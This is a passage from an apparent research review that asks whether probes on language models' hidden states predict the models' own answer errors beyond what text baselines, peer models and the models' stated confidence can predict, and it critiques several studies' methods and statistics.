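| Llama 3.2 3B | +24.9 (20.6 to 29.0) | +21.3 (19.5 to 22.9) |

These ranges understate the uncertainty and are not confidence intervals. Llama answered 131 of its 800 PopQA questions correctly, and every subset included all 131, so only the incorrect answers varied between subsets.

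Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama but has a margin close to that of Qwen3-1.7B, so size does not explain Llama's lead. Kazei suggests that a difference in training does. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and incorrectly, and the reports on Qwen3 describe no such stage.

Refusals count as incorrect in these tests, and Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions, compared with 2% for Qwen3-1.7B. To check whether the probe was only detecting refusals, Kazei removed them and trained the classifiers again. The accuracies, in percent, were:

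| Questions and model | Strongest baseline | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9 | 79.2 | +3.3 |
| PopQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 61.6 | 82.4 | +20.8 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0 | 69.4 | +9.4 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 56.5 | 74.2 | +17.7 |

Most of Llama's margin remains, so the probe detects more than refusals. But on PopQA, Llama's probe is only 3.2 points more accurate than Qwen's. The other 14.3 points of the gap between their margins come from Llama's weaker text baseline. The weaker baseline accounts for about four-fifths of the gap on PopQA and two-fifths on TriviaQA, although Kazei cites the same two baseline scores and concludes that a lower baseline does not explain the gap.

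The main question, then, is why the text predicts Llama's errors on PopQA so poorly. This may be partly due to the amount of data, since after Kazei removed the refusals, each balanced subset had 204 questions for Llama and 710 for Qwen3-1.7B. But the amount of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B had a small margin with only 258 questions.

The baselines may also be missing the most useful information. None of them uses page views or a question embedding, and Kazei's TF-IDF drops every word that occurs in only one training question. On PopQA, that removes most names and leaves little more than the question template. A baseline of this kind can learn that Llama is bad at naming directors, but not that it does better with famous films. Popularity should matter here, since Kazei sampled equally from five popularity bands. However, the bands were based on the popularity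 of the answer, not of the entity in the question.

Adding page views and an embedding would therefore probably shrink Llama's margin over the text baseline on PopQA. Eliminating the margin would be much harder, because the baseline would have to rise from 62% to 82%. The popularity thresholds that Ni and colleagues tested predicted whether a model would answer correctly with at most 70% accuracy, averaged over models. On TriviaQA, the wording varies more and the baseline is only 6.5 points better than guessing, so an embedding or a fine-tuned encoder might help more than popularity. Kazei acknowledges that the four baselines are probably a lower bound on how well a text classifier could do.

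Kazei also trained the probe on one of the three datasets and tested it on another, and reports that about 81% of its margin over the majority guess survived for Llama. That margin averaged 18.9 points within a dataset and 15.2 after transfer. The 81% does not measure how much of the margin over the text survives. More than half of the transferred margin comes from the two tests on ConfabQA, where a text baseline with domain and category was already 92% accurate. Llama got almost every question about recent events wrong, usually by refusing, so a probe that detects refusals would also do well there. Kazei did not repeat the transfer test without refusals.

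### Predicting a refusal

The last row of the ConfabQA table excludes correct answers and shows how well each method predicts whether the model will refuse or give a wrong answer. The probe beat the strongest text baseline by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and by 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. Llama refused 97.5% of the recent questions it failed, so the text alone already predicted refusals with 93.6% accuracy, and the probe's margin was only 2.2 points. On PopQA and TriviaQA, where dates are less of a clue, Llama's margins for predicting refusals were 18.4 and 25.4 points.

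Hidden states are likely to be more useful for predicting refusals than for predicting correctness, because whether the model refuses depends on its own computation, and the hidden state at the last prompt token is part of that computation. Qwen3-1.7B begins nearly all its refusals with "As of my knowledge cutoff", so at the last layer the probe is close to reading off the next word. Whether an answer is correct also depends on a fact about the world, which the model might not represent.

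Kazei tested this by changing the hidden states. Adding enough of the probe's refusal direction made 97% of 30 wrong answers begin like refusals, up from 10%, although only 30% became full refusals. Shifting the hidden states along the correctness direction made 17% of wrong answers correct, whether the shift was toward "correct" or "incorrect". The correctness direction therefore did not control whether the model recalled a fact.

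The contrast in margins is less certain for Qwen. Qwen3-1.7B had graded its own answers, and Kazei later had Gemini 3.1 Pro regrade them with web search. Under the new labels, the probe's margin over TF-IDF fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points for refusals and rose from 6.0 to 9.8 points for correctness, so the margin is now larger for correctness than for refusals.

### Question features in a looped model

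Kirin's study tests how much a nested gain depends on whether the baseline includes question features. Its target model, Ouro-RLTT, is a *looped* model, which runs its 48 layers four times for every token instead of once. The questions are synthetic logic puzzles that give facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers to each puzzle and took the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the answer, using only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point.

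On a first set of puzzles, the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities that the model had given to its own words. But the model gets harder puzzles wrong more often, and these probabilities reveal little about how hard a puzzle is. Kirin therefore generated 1,164 new puzzles and fixed a stronger baseline in advance. It added six features of the question: the prompt's length, the number of steps in the proof, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. The correct option would not be known for a new question, but Kirin included it because the hidden states partly reveal it.

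| Baseline | Baseline alone | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | +0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | +0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

Adding the question features cut the gain by about two-thirds. The two gains are not strictly comparable, because the first row uses the faulty combined classifier and its gain is in effect a subtraction. In the second row, the combined classifier scores 0.053 higher than the baseline, so the two inputs may hold partly different information, even though subtraction would give a gain of only 0.002 and suggest that the hidden states are redundant.

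The test set included only 59 wrong answers, too few to settle whether the gain is real. The result also depended on the arbitrary order in which the software assigned puzzles to folds. Over 31 random orders, the gain ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and its interval excluded zero in 16 of them.

### Two answers to the same question

Comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question holds difficulty fixed, so it doesn't have to be measured. The AUROC then counts only these pairs. A puzzle with three correct answers and one incorrect answer contributes three pairs, and a puzzle with four correct answers contributes none.

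A predictor that uses only the question must give both answers in a pair the same score, so it gets exactly 0.5 on this test, however well it judges difficulty. The same is true of a probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token. The test therefore needs hidden states from after the model has started to answer. It measures whether those states reveal how one attempt is going, not whether the model could have predicted its error before it began.

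On Kirin's second set of puzzles, the probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 test pairs from 43 puzzles, with an interval from 64% to 83%. The baseline with token probabilities and question features did so in 52%. Puzzle difficulty cannot explain the probe's result, because both answers in a pair are to the same puzzle.

The answers' wording can explain much of the hidden states' accuracy. Two attempts at a puzzle usually differ within the first 48 tokens, so the right text baseline for this test is a classifier that reads those tokens. TF-IDF on the prompt and those tokens was correct on 75% of the pairs, and fine-tuned DeBERTa on 72%. The hidden states did about as well as these text classifiers.

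Both may be detecting how early an answer reaches its conclusion. To get more pairs, Kirin scored every answer with a probe that had not trained on that answer's puzzle, which gave 237 pairs. In 78% of them, the incorrect answer reached its conclusion first, and the probe was right on 76% of those. When the incorrect answer took longer, the probe was right on only 52%, little better than guessing.

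The other results are inconclusive. On GSM8K, the probe was right on 53% of 253 pairs (interval 45% to 61%). On the model before its final round of training, it was right on 57% of 102 pairs of puzzle answers (interval 46% to 67%).

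## Other language models as outside observers

One advantage a probe has over a word count is its richer representation of the question. Using a second language model as the outside observer removes that advantage.

The most limited outside observer is a large embedding model, which turns text into vectors and does not answer the question. Ashuach and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which has eight billion parameters, about as many as their target models and some 350 times as many as the sBERT encoder that Seo and colleagues used. Ashuach and colleagues also trained peer probes on the target's correctness labels. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models on a target's record of right and wrong answers, so that the observer's representation of the question could adapt to the task.

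### Strength against purity

A strong observer picks up more of the information in the question, but it also has factual knowledge of its own. Seo and colleagues could argue that sBERT holds almost no facts, but that argument would fail for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is built on a Qwen3 language model (*Qwen3 Embedding*, 2025).

If a peer model firmly associates Hungerford with a country, the target model probably does too, because developers train most language models on similar text. A probe on the peer's hidden state can therefore use the peer's recall to predict whether the target will answer correctly. Such a probe is not a text-only baseline, because its prediction depends on what the peer has stored.

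Language models make similar enough errors for one model to help predict another's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the study accounted for models from the same company. Models may therefore become better observers of each other as they improve.

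A peer probe may match a self-probe because both detect successful recall and the two models tend to recall the same facts. Comparison with a strong observer can therefore understate the model-side signal, just as comparison with a weak baseline overstates it.

### Self-probes and peer probes on full test sets

Ashuach and colleagues predicted the errors of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. They took hidden states at the question's last token from every fifth layer, trained a logistic regression on each, and averaged the AUROCs over layers to avoid the advantage of picking the best one. The margin is the self-probe's score minus the score of the best outside observer, whether a peer or the embedding model.

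The table gives these margins for all test questions and for "split" questions, which only one of two models answered correctly.

| Target model | Questions | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | all | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.021 | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Gemma-2-9B | split | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 | −0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | all | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 | −0.005 | −0.014 |
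| Llama-3.1-8B | split | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 | +0.012 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | all | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | 0.000 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | split | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 | −0.060 |

On the full test sets, only Gemma's self-probe had a clear advantage, and only on factual questions. Among outside observers, Gemma's hidden states also usually predicted the other two models' errors best. The most likely explanation is that Gemma represents questions well in general, which helps a probe predict any model's errors.

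Ashuach and colleagues suspected that these results hide a private signal. Any two of the models got the same label on about 80% of factual questions, so a peer probe that detects the peer's own success will usually be right about the target too. The self-probe could therefore have private information that adds nothing to its score.

### Questions that only one of two models gets right

The probes' test set included only questions where the target and the peer had opposite labels, which removed the effect of agreement. Gemma and Llama, for example, had opposite labels on 1,588 of the 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The probes still learned from all the training questions. A peer probe trained only on questions with opposite labels could have detected whether the peer would succeed and predicted the opposite for the target.

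The self-probes now led in all nine factual comparisons, by 0.015 to 0.034, and every lead was statistically significant. They trailed in five of six mathematics comparisons. Probes with a hidden layer of their own gave similar results. The factual margin was about zero in the early layers and became reliably positive from around layer 10 to 15. Ashuach and colleagues interpret this as recall from memory, which builds up through the layers and differs between models. They suggest that difficulty in mathematics lies in the structure of the problem, which any model can represent.

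They then added a much larger model, Qwen-3-32B, both as a target and as an observer of the three smaller ones. The published factual margins of the smaller models stayed the same to the third decimal, although the larger model should have been a harder observer to beat, apparently because it was never the best observer on the factual questions. Two of the three Mintaka margins lost statistical significance, probably because the correction for multiple tests now covered more comparisons.

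On split GSM1K questions, by contrast, the self-probes fell far behind. Gemma's margin dropped from −0.035 to −0.133, Llama's from +0.012 to −0.090 and Qwen-2.5's from −0.060 to −0.173. GSM1K has only 1,000 questions, so these figures are noisy, but they don't support a private signal in arithmetic.

When Qwen-3-32B was the target, outside observers predicted its errors better than its own hidden states did on all five full test sets. On split questions, its self-probe led the outside observers by 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA, and matched them on Mintaka. When each probe was scored at its best layer instead of averaged across layers, the TriviaQA lead shrank to 0.012 and was not significant, although the paper's text describes the lead as significant under both methods.

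### How the selection can create a gap

Item response theory offers an argument for testing on split questions. In its simple formula, the odds of a right answer are exp(θ − b), where θ is ability and b is difficulty. If exactly one of two models was right, the odds that it was the target are

exp(θ_target − b) / exp(θ_peer − b) = exp(θ_target − θ_peer)

The difficulty b that both models share cancels, so a probe that detects only b would score 0.50 on split questions, however well it did on the full set.

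Selecting split questions is a problem because it affects the two probes differently. In training, the target usually gets a question right when the peer does. If the peer's hidden state reflects whether the peer will succeed, the peer probe learns to treat that signal as evidence that the target will succeed too. On split questions, the target is wrong whenever the peer is right, so the same signal pushes the probe toward the wrong prediction.

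An extreme case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two models each answer half the questions correctly and have the same label on 80% of them. The peer's hidden state shows perfectly whether the peer will be right, while the target's hidden state contains no information at all. These are the AUROCs for predicting the target's errors:

| Test questions | Peer probe | Self-probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
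| All | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Split | 0.00 | 0.50 | +0.50 |

The self-probe leads by 0.50 on split questions without having learned anything.

The effect would disappear if the peer probe measured shared difficulty perfectly, because in the simple model the peer's success would then add no information about the target's. But Cui and colleagues found that even fine-tuned encoders miss much of the difficulty that models share, so the peer's success still adds useful information.

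This criticism assumes that the peer has a private signal about itself, and it would be odd if the peer had one and the target did not. The criticism is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the size of the margin than to doubt private signals in general, because the margin combines the target's advantage with a disadvantage that the selection imposes on the peer.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examines test sets that people wrote to defeat a particular model. These sets lowered every model's score, but disproportionately lowered the score of the targeted model.

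Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, selected answers whose correctness conflicted with the model's own later judgement of them, although the two usually agree. Lu scored hidden states along a line from the average wrong answer to the average right one. In eight tests, Lu fitted the line on mathematics questions and applied it to film questions, or the reverse. In all eight, wrong answers that the model judged right scored higher than right answers that it judged wrong. Lu's hidden states come from the end of the answer, so the task differs from predicting errors from the question alone, but the same reasoning applies. If two labels conflict on every item in a test, a probe that follows the label not being tested scores below 0.50.

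### How close the scores are to guessing

Ashuach and colleagues also report the share of the gap closed, which lets readers calculate the observer's score as 1 − margin / share and add the margin to get the self-probe's. For Gemma on split TriviaQA questions, the margin is 0.034 and the share is 6.8%, so the best observer scores 1 − 0.034 / 0.068 = 0.50 and the self-probe scores about 0.53.

The same calculation gives these scores on split factual questions, with the best observer first and the self-probe second. Rounding in the published figures could shift each score by about 0.02.

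| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.55, 0.57 | 0.50, 0.53 | 0.48, 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.50 | 0.52, 0.54 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.50, 0.52 | 0.56, 0.57 | 0.56, 0.57 |

For Gemma on HotpotQA and Llama on TriviaQA, the self-probe does no better than guessing. It outperforms the best observer only because that observer seems to do slightly worse than guessing, as it would if its signal were reversed.

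In the other seven cases, the self-probe scores above 0.50, so the target's hidden states contain some information about which of two models will be right. Some of that information may still be available from the question alone. If Gemma is better than Llama at geography, any observer with both models' records could learn that. Outside observers reach 0.55 or 0.56 in three cases, so they evidently learn some of these differences.

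Llama's scores on split MATH problems are stranger, at about 0.39 for the best observer and 0.38 for its self-probe. Both probes tend to rank the problems Llama solved below the ones it failed, so shared difficulty has not cancelled out the way the simple formula predicts it should. This could happen if Llama's success depends less on difficulty than its peer's does, because the problems only Llama solves would then be harder, on average, than those only the peer solves.

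Ashuach and colleagues consider whether their factual result arises because split questions are harder and harder questions happen to favor self-probes. They reply that extra difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, but the peer probes lost much more. In the recovered scores, the contrast looks small. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the best observer fell from 0.73 to 0.50 and the self-probe from 0.75 to 0.53, so each lost more than 0.2 and the losses differ by less than 0.02.

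The reply also addresses only a shift that affects both probes equally. If the selection makes the peer's signal about its own success misleading, the peer probe should lose more, as they observed. The growth of the margin with depth does not settle the question either, because the peer's signal about its own success would presumably build up through its layers too.

The embedding model is a useful check because it doesn't answer the questions, so selecting questions based on models' answers can't bias the comparison against it. Self-probes also beat it on split factual questions. But they already had a small lead on the full factual sets, which may only mean that the embedding model represents these questions less well.

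A nested test that adds the target's hidden states to the peer's could be run on all questions, which would avoid the selection. Ashuach and colleagues compare the probes only one at a time. Another option is to pick contested questions using other models' labels, so that neither the target nor the observer determines the sample. Bao and colleagues similarly left out the model under study when they measured difficulty.

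### Observers trained on a model's record

Xiao and colleagues avoid the problem of selection by testing on full sets, and their observers are more flexible than probes. They fine-tuned a language model on about 10,000 exam questions from MMLU, each with the target model's name and a label for whether the target had answered correctly. The observer learned to output "yes" or "no", and its score was the probability of "yes". In the condition relevant here, called *answerless*, it saw the question but not the target's response.

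They trained each model to predict its own record and another model's. The AUROCs for three pairs of models were:

| Target model | Other model | Target predicts itself | Other model predicts target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | 0.730 | 0.737 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.728 | 0.703 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | 0.719 | 0.751 |
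| Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.756 | 0.714 |

A model predicts its own errors better than another model does in three of six comparisons, and worse in the other three. Some models are better predictors than others. For example, Qwen3-8B predicts both its own errors and Qwen2.5-7B's errors better than Qwen2.5-7B does.

Averaging the two differences within each pair cancels out this general skill. For the two largest models, the differences are +0.031 and −0.006, which average to about 0.013. The other two pairs average 0.009 and 0.005. All three averages are positive, but they could be noise, because Qwen2.5-7B's score for predicting itself varies by 0.011 between two runs in the table. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models in the same way, and their differences also average 0.013. They report similar results when they include only the questions where the two models differed.

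These experiments therefore allow for only a small private signal. Xiao and colleagues conclude more firmly that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness, and they illustrate this with accuracy figures. Llama3-70B predicted its own successes with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's successes with 78.2% accuracy. But the AUROCs are better evidence, because Llama3-70B answered about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would have done as well as either model.

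Fine-tuning also makes the predictor an altered copy of the target, so a probe on the original model's hidden states might detect information that the copy has lost.

Adding labels from other models helped far more than access to the target model. Xiao and colleagues trained one Qwen3-8B observer on the records of eight models and called it a *generalized correctness model*. Without seeing answers, it predicted Llama3.1-8B's successes with an AUROC of 0.781. The same observer trained on Llama's record alone scored 0.735, and Llama trained to predict itself scored 0.728. The generalized model had eight labels for each training question instead of one, which probably gave it a better estimate of how hard the questions are for language models in general.

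The higher scores in the same paper come from observers that also saw the target's response, so they don't measure how well an observer can predict an error before the model answers. With the response included, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.788 for Llama itself. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which lets it check the answer. The generalized model's score of 0.890 on Llama3.1-8B also depends on seeing the response.

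Studies of whether models can predict their own behavior, rather than their correctness, make the same comparison and also have mixed results. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict themselves reached 48.5% accuracy, while models trained to predict other models levelled off at 35.2%. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own and each other's responses to altered prompts, and found no advantage for self-prediction.

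### What models say about their own chances

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to predict, before trying each question, whether they could answer it. They then picked a typical model for each benchmark and sampled its yes-or-no judgement 20 times. The table compares the AUROC of that model's own judgements with that of the average judgement of all the models and that of a simple classifier on surface features of the question's text.

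| Benchmark | Model | Own judgement | All models | Question text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (law) | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 |
| MMLU-Pro (exams) | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 |
| SQuAD (facts) | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 |
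| SQuAD (facts) | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 |

The average of all the models predicts a model's success better than the model's own judgement in every row but one, where they are almost equal. On law, mathematics and exam questions, even the question's surface features predict its success at least as well as the model's own judgement.

Moran and Whiting also compared models in pairs, testing whether the model that was more confident on a question also did better on it. This comparison treats both models alike, so it avoids the one-sided selection in the split-question tests. The correlation was tiny (0.037 on SQuAD, where 1 is perfect) and disappeared for models of similar overall accuracy. It persisted only in mathematics, where reasoning models often worked out the problem while deciding whether they could solve it.

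A model's stated confidence may leave out information that its hidden states contain. On several benchmarks, a model's yes-or-no judgement predicted its success less well than a simple classifier that also used the reasoning written before that judgement. For GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, the classifier scored 0.706, compared with 0.632 for the model's own judgement.

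## Transfer to new kinds of questions

In most of the comparisons so far, the training and test questions came from the same dataset, which favors a text classifier. A classifier trained on a few thousand TriviaQA questions may have learned that the target model does badly on opera and well on geography. That helps it predict errors on other TriviaQA questions but not on questions about Olympic medals. A probe that detected the model's confidence should not have this limitation, because low confidence ought to predict a wrong answer on any subject.

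One can therefore train the probe and the text classifier on one dataset and test their *transfer*, meaning how well they work on another dataset without further training. If only the probe still works, the argument goes, it must be detecting something more general than the topics a model fails on. Seo and colleagues ran a milder version of this test by holding out some domains within a dataset. Cencerrado and colleagues tested transfer between whole datasets and concluded that hidden states hold a deeper signal than the quirks of one set of questions.

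### From trivia to cities, medals and arithmetic

Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they used 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose a layer and then set those questions aside. They computed the probe's direction from the hidden states at that layer for other TriviaQA questions, subtracting the average for questions the model answered wrong from the average for those it answered right (a *difference of means*).

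The text-only baseline was an assessor trained on the same labels. It applied logistic regression to 3,072-dimensional question embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model. For comparison, the researchers also asked each target model how confident it was, as a percentage, that it could answer.

The new questions asked for the year a notable person was born, the country a city is in, the country that won gold in an Olympic event, the result of a single arithmetic operation, or the answer to a GSM8K word problem. Each cell gives the assessor's AUROC followed by the probe's.

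| Target model | TriviaQA | Notable People | Cities | Medals | Math Operations | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.852, 0.804 | 0.630, 0.722 | 0.663, 0.732 | 0.623, 0.680 | 0.528, 0.858 | 0.558, 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.759, 0.826 | 0.583, 0.708 | 0.672, 0.880 | 0.568, 0.770 | 0.449, 0.835 | 0.573, 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.807, 0.758 | 0.723, 0.800 | 0.708, 0.842 | 0.622, 0.586 | 0.400, 0.837 | 0.584, 0.601 |
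| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.790, 0.735 | 0.709, 0.825 | 0.663, 0.879 | 0.601, 0.638 | 0.337, 0.847 | 0.576, 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.846, 0.796 | 0.673, 0.760 | 0.710, 0.880 | 0.638, 0.645 | 0.493, 0.782 | 0.559, 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.789, 0.734 | 0.623, 0.680 | 0.682, 0.840 | 0.626, 0.670 | 0.454, 0.844 | 0.598, 0.578 |

The assessor beats the probe on TriviaQA for every model except Llama 3.3 70B, but the probe does better on Notable People, Cities and Math Operations for all six models. Cencerrado and colleagues report that the probe beats the best baseline on Notable People by 10 to 22 points, but the difference calculated from their scores is 6 to 12 points.

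The paper also calls the probe the strongest method on Medals, but the assessor beats it by 0.036 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and the probe leads by only 0.007 for Mistral 7B. The models' stated confidence was usually a weak predictor, but for Llama 3.3 70B on Math Operations it scored 0.913 and beat the probe. The choice of layer may have lowered the probe's score there. Layer 76 was the best for TriviaQA, but the probe would have scored 0.979 on Math Operations at layer 32.

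No method did well on GSM8K. Even at the best layer for that dataset, chosen with hindsight, the TriviaQA direction scored only 0.55 to 0.68. This counts against the idea that the direction measures confidence in general, since confidence should matter for word problems too. When Cencerrado and colleagues computed a direction from GSM8K itself, it classified 65% to 67% of the problems correctly, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The hidden states therefore contain some information about success on GSM8K even before the model has worked through a problem, but mostly along a different direction from the one that works on trivia.

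Directions from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other. The main exceptions were Notable People and Cities, whose directions were similar to each other and to the one from TriviaQA. Cencerrado and colleagues accept that some of the directions from the smaller datasets probably capture cues specific to one dataset.

### Rankings transfer better than thresholds

AUROC measures only how well a predictor ranks questions. To decide when to decline a question, a system also needs a threshold, and thresholds transferred much less well. For Qwen 2.5 7B on Cities, the TriviaQA direction had an AUROC of 0.842, but with a threshold from TriviaQA it classified only 51.5% of the questions correctly. A direction and threshold from Cities classified 76.2% correctly. For Llama 3.3 70B, the results were much closer, at 79.7% with the direction and threshold from TriviaQA and 80.8%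 with those from Cities.

For some models, therefore, the same score meant a different chance of success on trivia than on cities, which should not happen with a good confidence estimate. The difference may be an artifact of the prompts, since each dataset's prompt included its own worked examples, which could have shifted all of its hidden states together. Either way, using the probe on a new kind of question would require some labelled examples to reset the threshold.

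Thresholds may also explain some of the failures in Kazei's transfer tests, which measured accuracy. Llama 3.2 3B kept most of its margin over the majority guess, but Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B lost theirs. In the worst case, a probe trained on Gemma's ConfabQA answers was 38.3% accurate on PopQA, where always predicting the more common outcome would have given 80.2%. A probe can score that badly and still rank the questions well if its threshold is far off.

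### A different classifier as well as a different input

The probe and the assessor differ in their classifiers as well as their inputs. The probe uses a difference of means, which only requires computing two averages, while the assessor uses logistic regression, which adjusts every weight to fit the training labels. Logistic regression can therefore rely on combinations of inputs that separate right from wrong answers in TriviaQA but nowhere else. Cencerrado and colleagues attribute the assessor's poor transfer to this kind of overfitting. If they are right, some of the probe's advantage may come from its simpler classifier rather than the hidden states.

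They also trained a more flexible assessor on the same embeddings, using *boosted trees*, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Averaging their scores over the six target models gives:

| Classifier and input | TriviaQA | Notable People | Cities | Medals | Math Operations | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, embeddings | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
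| Logistic regression, embeddings | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Difference of means, hidden states | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

The boosted trees beat the probe on TriviaQA for all six models, including Llama 3.3 70B, but did worst on four of the five new datasets. Both assessors had the same input, so the differences between them come from the classifier.

On Notable People, replacing the trees with logistic regression raised the average by 0.09, and the probe was another 0.09 higher. A still simpler classifier on the embeddings might therefore have matched the probe there. The choice of classifier is less likely to explain the probe's other large gains. On Cities, the probe's lead over logistic regression is almost three times as large as the difference between the two assessors. On Math Operations, both assessors were slightly worse than guessing, and the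 probe was far ahead. This rough extrapolation suggests that the hidden states contributed something on those two datasets.

A better check would be to also compute a difference of means on the embeddings. If this classifier transferred as well as the probe, the hidden states would have added nothing beyond the text embedding. Cencerrado and colleagues do not include this control in their appendices, and report only logistic regression and boosted trees for the embeddings.

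The result is hard to predict because a difference of means sometimes reflects the topic. To tell refusals from wrong answers, Kazei computed two directions in Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states, one as a difference of means and one with logistic regression, and they were 63 degrees apart. The difference of means picked up more of the questions' subject matter, including whether they concerned current events, which could make it transfer worse to new kinds of questions.

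The mismatch also affects the comparison on TriviaQA, where the assessor may lead only because logistic regression fits the data more closely than a difference of means. Ashuach and colleagues used logistic regression for both inputs and found that hidden states had a small advantage over embeddings on factual questions.

### Popularity also transfers

If the TriviaQA direction mainly separates questions about famous things from questions about obscure ones, the probe would transfer well, because models tend to know more about famous people in any dataset. It would then be relying on fame, which anyone can look up. Notable People and Cities both ask about a single named entity, which might be why their directions resemble each other.

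Models contain information about popularity. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measured the average log probability that 22 models gave to the tokens of entities' names. The rank correlation between this measure and Wikipedia page views averaged 0.70 across the models and was at least 0.51 for every model. A model computes these probabilities from its hidden states, so a probe trained on those states could plausibly use information about popularity.

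Some of Cencerrado and colleagues' examples fit this explanation. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, the probe gave its highest scores to Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and its lowest to the actors Jim Carter and David Keith. Among the wrong answers, one of the highest scores went to A. A. Milne, whose birth year the model gave as 1892 instead of 1882. The researchers interpret the pattern as confidence, and the model may well have been confident about Milne. But a probe that detected only fame would also give Milne a high score, because he is a famous writer.

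Popularity is a less convincing explanation for Cities. On PopQA, a place's popularity had no visible relationship with whether models could name its country, probably because the name often reveals the country. An assessor could also judge from the text how revealing a name is, but one trained on trivia would have had little opportunity to learn that this matters.

Popularity cannot explain the results on Math Operations, which has questions such as 927 plus 855 or 531 times 955. The probe presumably had few or no arithmetic examples in its training data, yet it scored between 0.78 and 0.86. This is the best evidence in the study that the direction captures something broader than familiarity with names. The direction may still not be specific to the target model. Multiplying three-digit numbers is harder than adding them, so a rule that predicts an error whenever the question contains "times"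 might do well. The assessor had no arithmetic labels to learn such a rule from. For DeepSeek, its AUROC of 0.337 means it ranked the problems in the wrong order about two-thirds of the time.

A simple popularity baseline for Notable People could rank people by page views. It would need no training, so nothing would have to transfer from other kinds of questions. Cencerrado and colleagues did not report one. Testing the probe on people with similar page views would be even more informative, because fame could no longer help it predict errors.

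Errors about famous subjects would be another hard test. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* reports how well existing detectors separated a Llama model's correct answers from two kinds of wrong answers. AUROCs were 0.86 to 0.93 for wrong answers unrelated to the model's associations with the subject, and 0.48 to 0.69 for wrong answers that drew on those associations. The second kind was more common for popular subjects. A probe could therefore transfer well between datasets where most errors concern obscure subjects and then fail on one where most concern famous subjects.

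Refusals could also explain the probe's transfer. Some of the models sometimes answered "I don't know", and the probe gave these answers lower scores than other wrong answers. A probe that detects an upcoming refusal will work on any dataset where the model refuses often. Unlike popularity, an upcoming refusal is a fact about the model, but it concerns whether the model will attempt an answer rather than whether that answer will be correct. Cencerrado and colleagues' transfer scores include the refusals, so readers can't tell how much of the transfer comes from detecting them.

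### Narrow training can make either predictor fail

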